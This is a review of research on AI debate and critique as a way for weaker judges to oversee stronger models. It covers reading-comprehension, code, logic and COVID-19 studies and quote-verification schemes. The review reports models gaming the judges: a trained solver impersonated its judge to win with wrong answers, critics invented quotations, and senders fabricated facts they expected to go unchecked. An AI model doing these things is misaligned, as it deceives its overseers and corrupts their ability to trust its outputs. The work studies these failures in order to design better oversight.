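To learn what argument adds when evidence is shared, researchers need to give the judge access to the source during the debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. The judges could search for the answer but couldn't read the whole story.

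The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Each argument ran up to 500 characters and came with one to three short snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times higher if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges saw the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, or the story with both snippets and arguments. This is a version of the four-arm test in which every judge has limited access to the source.

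The researchers had used wrong answers that tempted hurried readers, careful readers or both, and they reported accuracy separately for each group.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

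The snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every group, and the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story, so the snippets also showed hurried judges where to look. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they distrusted the arguments and had stopped using them.

These writers had argued for their own answers without responding to each other, so rebuttals might have helped the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this. The researchers hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and allowed them five minutes for each judgement, with the option to abstain.

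Judges who saw the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also saw the opening arguments and 72.2% for those who saw the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no significant effect.

Weak writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were meant to attack.

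However, they noticed two kinds of questions. On some, one answer was plainly false, and the honest writer could build a case around key passages while the dishonest writer had to lie or quote out of context. On others, such as questions about a story's mood, both answers were defensible and the contest was more even. The honest writer therefore had the clearest advantage on questions that a passage could settle, and on those the judge already had the snippets.

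### Mathematics and logic in full view

Time limits still leave the judge short of evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues closed this gap more fully by using tasks with no hidden source. They took 128 questions from each of five text datasets: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics, with candidate solutions written as code), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GPQA. A sixth dataset, MMMU, combined text with images that the judge could see. The debaters and judges were the same models as in their hidden-text experiment.

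Debate beat random consultancy on these tasks too. Against the judge working alone, the results on the text questions were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the two middle judges slightly or not at all. It made no significant difference on the image questions.

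They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge itself made a logical error, and often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The 12 TruthfulQA failures were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer, and only one was impossible to settle without outside information. Across both sets, the judge mostly failed to use information it already had.

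These tests don't fully separate a lack of facts from a lack of reasoning skill. Someone who has never studied chemistry lacks both on a GPQA chemistry question, even though everyone sees the same text. The logic puzzles separate the two better because they state all the premises. The judges are also models from 2024 or earlier, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that ordinary training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to judge debates.

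### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used stronger models and found clear gains from debate in some cases. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In debate, the model that wrote the solution defended it, while a critic chose whether to agree or disagree. The paper compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

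The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The first score combines the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct with the proportion of correct solutions that were accepted, and the second does the same for rejected and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly. The researchers also reviewed samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

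| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
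| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Three of the five pairings gained 7 to 16 points, depending on the pairing and prompt. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements without testing them.

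Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They did rule out the simpler explanation that debate helps whenever the debater model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true in every pairing, including those where debate didn't help.

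Most of the benefit came from rejecting incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected barely changed. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that F1 can change when a judge merely says "correct" more or less often. For example, if half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40, though both are right half the time. The debate results partly answer this objection, because a judge who merely became stricter would also have rejected more correct solutions.

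The same commenter called the set-up a grader with extra steps because the critic was free to agree, and the researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their results therefore show that a good second opinion helps, but not that assigning the critic to argue the other side would help.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the judge saw only the solution and each side's opening statement, macro-F1 in the successful pairings was statistically indistinguishable from that in full debate, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts were the same. If the aim is one verdict on one solution, a single independent critique is enough and takes less computation.

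### Debate as a training signal

Elasky and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained against the judge. Training changes the problem, because rewarding a model for convincing a judge also rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this kind of reward hacking in their mathematics experiment, where one model was trained as both solver and critic.

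The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win with wrong solutions. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

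With a critic, the late-stage solver didn't show these behaviours. The critic also raised the solver's best accuracy by two points. This closed about 45% of the gap between a solver without a critic and one rewarded for answers that were actually correct, which peaked at 77.3%. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

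One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for defeating them, and it learned to nitpick solutions regardless of its prompt. The word limit that stopped it from winning by being long-winded may also have left too little room to explain a subtle mistake. A critic rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too noisy or too hard to change.

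Here, letting the solver reply to the critic helped only when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often by inventing quotations from the solution, even though the judge had the full text. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

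Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, report something similar for code, logic puzzles and formal proofs. They imitated training by generating several outputs and choosing the one the judge scored highest. Where this led debaters to exploit the judge's errors, extra rounds reduced the problem. Rebuttals may therefore help little when debaters are untrained, and more once one side has learned through optimisation how to fool the judge.

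The two studies had different results on whether the critic has to train as well. Gould, Martin and colleagues found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic that didn't train was no better than no critic. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to easier problems that the starting model could already mostly solve.

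### What argument adds once the evidence is shared

A judge can have all the evidence and still miss the part that matters. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic might name an input on which a program fails, or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule. The judge already had everything needed to find that input or grid, but checking it once the critic had named it was much easier than searching for it. The snippets in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment helped in a similar way, by pointing hurried readers to the relevant part of the text.

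Argument helps a judge most dependably when it points to something the judge can then verify. This explains why one good critique can be enough, and why a critique doesn't help a judge who only summarises it. When the judge can't verify what the critic points to, these experiments give little reason to expect a gain. The arguments about stories gave readers no measurable help, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that a weak judge could be less accurate with debate than without it.

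Even when the judge has the relevant document, a critic is worth adding if the document is too long to search or its implications are hard to follow, and if the critic has done better than the judge on similar questions with known answers. Debate during training is justified for a different reason. A critic can keep a solver from learning to exploit the judge, even when it adds only a couple of points to the solver's best accuracy. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjects without checkable answers.

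## Debates about real-world facts

Questions about the real world, unlike questions about a hidden story, aren't based on a single text. A program therefore can't check everything the debaters say against one source, and either debater can bring in facts it remembers from training. Two experiments tested debate on publicly available facts, with judges who had to rely on what the AI systems told them.

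### Unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exascale computers, mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each topic has a true and a false general belief, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. Each topic also has ten subtopics, each with one true and one false statement. One question about fusion is whether a European reactor produced a record 59 megajoules or never generated any plasma.

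Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each of the 100 subtopics over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn and no documents to quote. Each debater had to argue consistently with the general belief behind its statement. They wrote each round at the same time, so neither could see the other's turn for that round. In one debate, the honest debater's opponent argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." In the same round, the honest debater said that Concorde entered service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973.

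The study used answers from 507 people, who were told not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. Each person chose a statement, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Some then discussed the question with other participants or with two AI models, but the answers below are from before any discussion.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
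|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with models) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The main result is the 16-point rise in the top row (p = 0.028). This group started below 50%, so some of the rise may be a return towards chance, and its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. The next two groups had followed the same procedure up to this point. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This gain is smaller but more reliable, because it comes from 324 people instead of 92.

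Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group in the top row finished about 9 points ahead of people who had questioned a consultant, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also improved by about 19 points more, with a margin of about 17, but it had started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

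Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. If the debate had taught them that supersonic airliners existed, they should also have done better on the related question. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who were asked about the subtopic they had read about. Carro and colleagues think this shows that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% wasn't significantly better than chance.

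The researchers also didn't have experts check the statements. For instance, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might dispute depending on what counts as an organ.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting 216 of these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups after the debate. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028), but it was calculated from the same answers as the individual results, so it isn't independent evidence that debate works.

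Weighting votes by confidence has some support. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample.

People who talked to each other online for three to ten minutes didn't become more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. None of them could look anything up, so they could only share facts that someone in the group already knew or had read in the debate.

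### COVID-19 claims with web sources

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave their debaters documents. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset that labels each one true or false according to scientific papers. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions between rounds.

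For each claim, the researchers ran a web search, collected the top 15 results, and had GPT-4o expand the search extracts into longer passages. They included misinformation, which they often had to search for separately, so that the side arguing for the wrong answer also had something to cite. The debaters highlighted short pieces of evidence and gave a web address for each. Because they worked from GPT-4o's expanded text, a highlighted phrase might not appear on the cited page.

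The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
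| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate scored 10 points higher than consultancy (p < 0.01). Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate and worse after consultancy. Their Brier score, where lower is better and always saying 50% gives 0.25, went from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

However, the debate judges were a more careful group and had more practice than the consultancy judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were only slightly more accurate before the sessions, but careful people may also learn more from what they read.

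The consultancy average also combines two very different results. Based on Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges kept behaving this way, consultancy would do as well as debate if the consultant argued for the correct answer in about 70% of sessions, and better if it did so more often.

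### What judges believed beforehand

Both teams wanted to know whether debate can correct people who start out with a mistaken view. In the COVID-19 study, debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The paper emphasises this difference, but most of it comes from how the two groups responded to the consultant. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

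In the technology study, accuracy rose more among people with the wrong general belief. In the main debate group, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4% for them and from 61.7% to 70.2% for people with the right general belief. Neither change was significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve. After the debate, most people with the wrong general belief still chose the false statement.

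Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is missing a fact, and a photograph of Concorde with a flight timetable would probably correct them. The honest debater could only assert that Concorde flew, and more than half of the people who held this belief remained unconvinced.

### Model judges that may already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave the technology debates to eight AI models, in both orders of presentation.

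| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. The judges started with high scores because the facts were probably in their training data, as the researchers acknowledge. When a judge can already answer correctly, a debate mostly tests whether a persuasive opponent can move it to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's gain could have come from new facts or from reminders of facts already in its training data. The larger models may also have had about as much knowledge as the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues found no gain from critics that were no better than the judge.

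Gemma's result largely reflects the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama had a similar bias. A judge that favours whichever argument comes first will average about 50% accuracy over both orders, however good the evidence is.

To imitate judges who start out wrong, the researchers told the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The models were to decide using only that belief and the debate, not their general knowledge, and to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2's score rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

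These numbers support only weak conclusions. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time by default, so it was role-playing when it scored 16.7%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect how models balance conflicting instructions. They also altered the internal activations of the three small models to instill the belief more firmly, but debate still didn't significantly improve any of them.

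Panels of models with assigned beliefs gained little from discussion. The majority-vote accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which wasn't significant, and seven copies did no better than three. Making three copies agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic profiles, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though it's unclear whether the models or the profiles made the difference.

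Rahman and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge the same claims.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

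The paper concludes that persona-based judges could supervise more reliably than people. But 78.5% is a final accuracy, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about COVID-19, so the figure doesn't show how much the debate contributed. The persona judges also had different instructions, which told them to challenge claims without citations. After consultancies, giving GPT-4o personas raised its agreement with the people it was imitating from 52.2% to 64.7%. Personas didn't raise agreement after debates, where it was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one.

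The same team also tested debate on climate claims, using only AI models as judges. Accuracy rose when consultants argued for the correct answer and fell sharply when they argued for the wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. The dataset had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

### Checking a fact or weighing how it sounds

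The judges in both studies had no way to check a stated fact against its source. People reading the technology debates had only their memory and their sense of what was plausible. The COVID-19 judges saw citations but had no access to the cited pages. The instructions for the persona judges described evidence as "verified", but this meant only that it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address.

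Three of the COVID-19 transcripts show how checking might have changed the outcome. In one consultancy, the judge began 75% confident in the correct answer, that researchers had shown that air conditioning carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant mentioned a study of a restaurant outbreak in Guangzhou, which suggested that air conditioning might have helped the droplets spread, but then blamed the direction of the airflow. The judge ended 100% confident in the wrong answer. The relevant study was in the citations, and the judge might have reached a different verdict after reading it or hearing from an opponent who had.

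In another consultancy, a consultant without web access told a model judge that two studies showed men took as many precautions as women. The judge asked about sample sizes, and the consultant replied that one study had over 2,000 participants and the other over 3,000. The consultant gave no link to either study, so the judge could not check these details, but it still accepted the consultant's wrong answer.

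Checking sources would have helped less in a debate over the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, which the dataset labels false. One debater cited a finding that 43% of male plasma donors had enough antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. The honest debater conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but argued that their levels fall faster. The judge switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Opening the links would have shown whether the figures were genuine, but the debaters also disagreed about whether the claim referred to early or lasting levels, which is a reasoning dispute.

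Debate helped people, which is surprising if they could only weigh how the claims sounded. In the economists' models, a listener learns nothing from an assigned advocate who can say anything. Yet readers of the technology debates gained about ten points, even though the debaters had no documents. Some readers may have remembered Concorde once a debater named it. The false side also had to fit its story to everything else the reader knew, which is hard when claiming that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Models may also be less convincing when they argue against what they know. In a test on moral and other opinion questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models persuaded a judge more often when they defended the answer they had favoured beforehand.

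None of these would protect a judge from a better liar with a more plausible falsehood. Almost all the technology questions are evidence disputes that a reference book could settle, so the study does show that unsupported argument can help people somewhat when they lack a fact. It can't show how much better they would do if they had the fact. The COVID-19 study is closer to real use because its debaters had conflicting sources and its judges could ask questions, but it can't separate the effects of the citations, the arguments and the choice of judges.

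Either design could easily let half the judges look up one disputed statement, or read one cited page, before deciding. For model judges, the questions should also be about events after their training data ends, and the debaters should have documents to draw on. The judge's accuracy before the debate would then be near chance, as it is with a story hidden from the judge.

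## Preventing invented evidence

We can expect opposed debaters to produce a decisive document only if the judge can verify it. If the judge can't, a debater who has no such document can make one up. It could quote a line that isn't in the story, cite a study that nobody carried out, or invent log entries for a run that never happened. The opponent may know that the evidence is false and say so, but an opponent assigned to the other side would deny genuine evidence too, so the judge can't use the denial to tell whether the evidence is real.

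Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule for their human debates, because an honest debater can misread the story and a judge can't always tell whether someone lied. Their judges still tended to rule firmly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. But a dishonest debater could sometimes convince the judge that the honest one had lied, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

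The easiest precaution is to tell the debaters not to invent anything, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective-story debates. They also barred new evidence from the rebuttals, so that a debater couldn't introduce an invented fact when the opponent had no turn left to answer it. But these rules were only instructions in a prompt. A debater trained to win would have a reason to break them, and a judge who hadn't read the story would be unlikely to notice.

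### Matching quotes against the source

Khan and colleagues used a program to check quotes, in four steps:

1. The debater puts a pair of tags around each quote.
2. The program removes the punctuation from the quote and from the story, and converts both to lower case.
3. It searches the story for the quote as an exact string of characters.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quote verified. Otherwise it labels the quote unverified.

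Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. If a debater left out the tags, the program ignored the quote, and the judge was supposed to give it no more weight than an unverified one.

The labels help only if the judge uses them, and at first the model judge didn't. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. With their early instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever side's quotes they relabelled. After they explained the labels more explicitly, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest debater's were. Because the judge then relied on the labels, labelling errors would mislead it.

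The check also influenced which arguments reached the judge. The program labelled the quotes in all 16 versions of an argument before another model chose between them, so that model could reject a version with an invented quote.

Michael and colleagues also certified quotes as word-for-word extracts and highlighted them in the transcript. A side panel listed all the quotes in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge see how they fitted together. The web addresses that Rahman and colleagues required were a weaker check, because a judge who can't open an address learns only that the debater named a source.

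Suppose a story contains the sentence "I never said he stole the money." The two kinds of check would handle various tricks as follows:

| What the debater does | Khan and colleagues' quote check | A web address the judge can't open |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a passage | Labels it unverified | Misses it |
| Quotes only "he stole the money" | Labels it verified | Misses it |
| Changes a character's question into a statement by replacing the question mark | Labels it verified | Misses it |
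| Paraphrases the story falsely | Gives it no label | Misses it |
| Paraphrases the story accurately | Gives it no label | Can't confirm it |
| Quotes a false source accurately | Labels it verified | Misses it |

An opponent who has the story can answer the misleading extract by quoting the whole sentence, which the program will also verify. Because the program rules out invented passages, the opponent only has to supply the missing context. Paraphrase is harder to check, since a program that looks for exact strings can't distinguish a fair summary from a false one. The opponent has to find a quote that contradicts the summary, and there may not be one if the debater has invented an event that the story never mentions.

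A string match can't show that a source is false. Some of the sources in the COVID-19 debates were misinformation, so a judge might have found the quoted words on the cited page and still been misled. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI system that argues from a curated collection of evidence used in American competitive debating, and warns that selective use of such evidence can produce "factually referenced but misleading" claims. The system's developers haven't thoroughly tested it against tampered evidence.

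Other kinds of evidence need other tools. Michael and colleagues suggest code interpreters for debates about programs, and Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. An interpreter could also correct the judge. In one debate reported by Elasky and colleagues, a program had passed all ten of its tests and both debaters had correctly described how it worked, but the judge model overruled them because of a bug it had made up. It wrote that the program would corrupt its data when a certain variable equalled −1, although the line just above the one it cited skips that case. It then made two contradictory claims about the program's output for one example, and running the program on that example would have shown that both were wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their prompt encouraged these errors by telling the judge to construct its own counterexample.

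### What forgery does to a genuine document

Forgeries also make genuine evidence less convincing. Take the earlier example in which a judge gives claim H a probability of 0.5, and a damning document exists only if H is false. If the document exists, the opponent of H has it with probability q = 0.9 and, if so, shows it. Suppose an opponent without the document shows a forged one with probability f, and the judge can't tell it from the real one.

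If H is false, the judge sees a document with probability q + (1 − q)f, because the opponent either has the real one or may forge it. If H is true, any document is a forgery, and the judge sees one with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that H is false once the judge has seen a document is

(q + (1 − q)f) / (q + (1 − q)f + f).

With q = 0.9, this is (0.9 + 0.1f) / (0.9 + 1.1f).

| Chance of forgery (f) | Probability that H is false, given a document | Judge's overall accuracy |
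|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 72.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the judge rejects H after seeing a document and accepts H otherwise. Without forgery, the judge errs only when H is false and the opponent lacks the document. If every opponent without the document forges one, the judge learns nothing from seeing a document, and an honest opponent with a genuine one has no advantage over a forger.

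An imperfect check can still be useful. Reducing successful forgeries from half of the opportunities to a tenth raises the judge's accuracy by 18 points, while eliminating the rest adds only 4.5 more.

### How often to check

A judge who can't check everything can still discourage forgery by checking some evidence at random and penalising what turns out to be false. Suppose a debater gains g from a forgery that nobody checks, loses L if a check exposes it, and gets nothing if it doesn't forge. If the judge checks with probability p, forging is worth

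(1 − p)g − pL

on average. This is negative when p(g + L) is greater than g, so checking deters forgery if

p > g / (g + L).

| Penalty (L) | Share of evidence the judge must check |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | More than 50% |
| 9 times the gain | More than 10% |
| 99 times the gain | More than 1% |

If the only penalty for forging evidence is losing the debate, L may be zero, because a debater with no real evidence expected to lose anyway. Even checking every document would only leave that debater indifferent between forging and not forging. To deter forgery, the penalty has to be worse than an ordinary defeat.

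The formula also assumes that a check always detects a forgery. If it detects only half of them, the judge must check twice as often, or more than 20% of the time when the penalty is nine times the gain. Checks can also mistake genuine evidence for forgery. With the same penalty, a debater with a genuine document does better to withhold it if the chance of a wrongful penalty is above 10%. Large penalties therefore need reliable checks, which fits with why Michael and colleagues are reluctant to punish every apparent lie as heavily as possible.

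During training, developers can subtract the penalty from the model's reward. It's less clear what would deter a model after training, when the penalty may be only a sentence in its instructions. The checks also have to be unpredictable, because a debater that knows which claims the judge can't or won't check can lie about those.

### Language models facing limited checks

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested how language models behave when a listener can check only some of what they say. In their game, MixTalk, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message to a receiver. A tool can check half of these facts. The receiver gets two to four checks in the 12-fact version and three to eight in the 24-fact version, and each check it uses lowers its reward. It then estimates the value of every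 fact. The sender's reward rises if the receiver overestimates certain facts, falls slightly for each fact the sender states, and falls sharply if a check exposes a lie.

Five models played both roles against each other in 30 environments: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far each sender's statements were from the truth, giving more weight to the facts that mattered more to the sender. The scores for the 12-fact version were:

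| Sender | False statements about checkable facts | False statements about uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the five models misstated uncheckable facts more than checkable ones, as one would expect if the risk of a check deterred them. The comparison is rough because the two sets of facts may not have mattered equally to the sender. The penalty didn't stop Grok, Kimi or Gemini from lying about facts that the receiver could check. Kimi benefited from lying in the small version, but receivers caught its lies more often in the large one, where Grok overtook it as the best sender.

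To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver play under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could not check anything, false statements of both kinds rose sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of any fact the sender mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking, less accurate with limited checking and least accurate with none.

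The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about debate. The version without checks also made it free to state a fact, so some of the increase in lying may have come from Grok simply saying more. The comparison used only one pair of models. And there was one sender with no opponent, so nobody who knew the truth could tell the receiver which statement to check or mention the facts that Grok had left out. (Getting a debater to disclose what it would rather omit needs other methods, which the next section covers.)

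Receivers also varied in how well they used their checks. GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of the facts were roughly as accurate as the other models', but it spent two to four times as much on checking in the small version, so its average payoff was negative. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok, as receiver, a summary of how often the best receivers had checked each kind of fact. In the large version, the summary cut Grok's spending on checks by about 19% without making its estimates less accurate.

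### When claims outnumber checks

Debaters can also get false claims past a judge by making more claims than anyone has time to check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with one persuader. The AI systems moved opinions more than any human group did, even after the elite debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its methods.

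The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the coached debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over them fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

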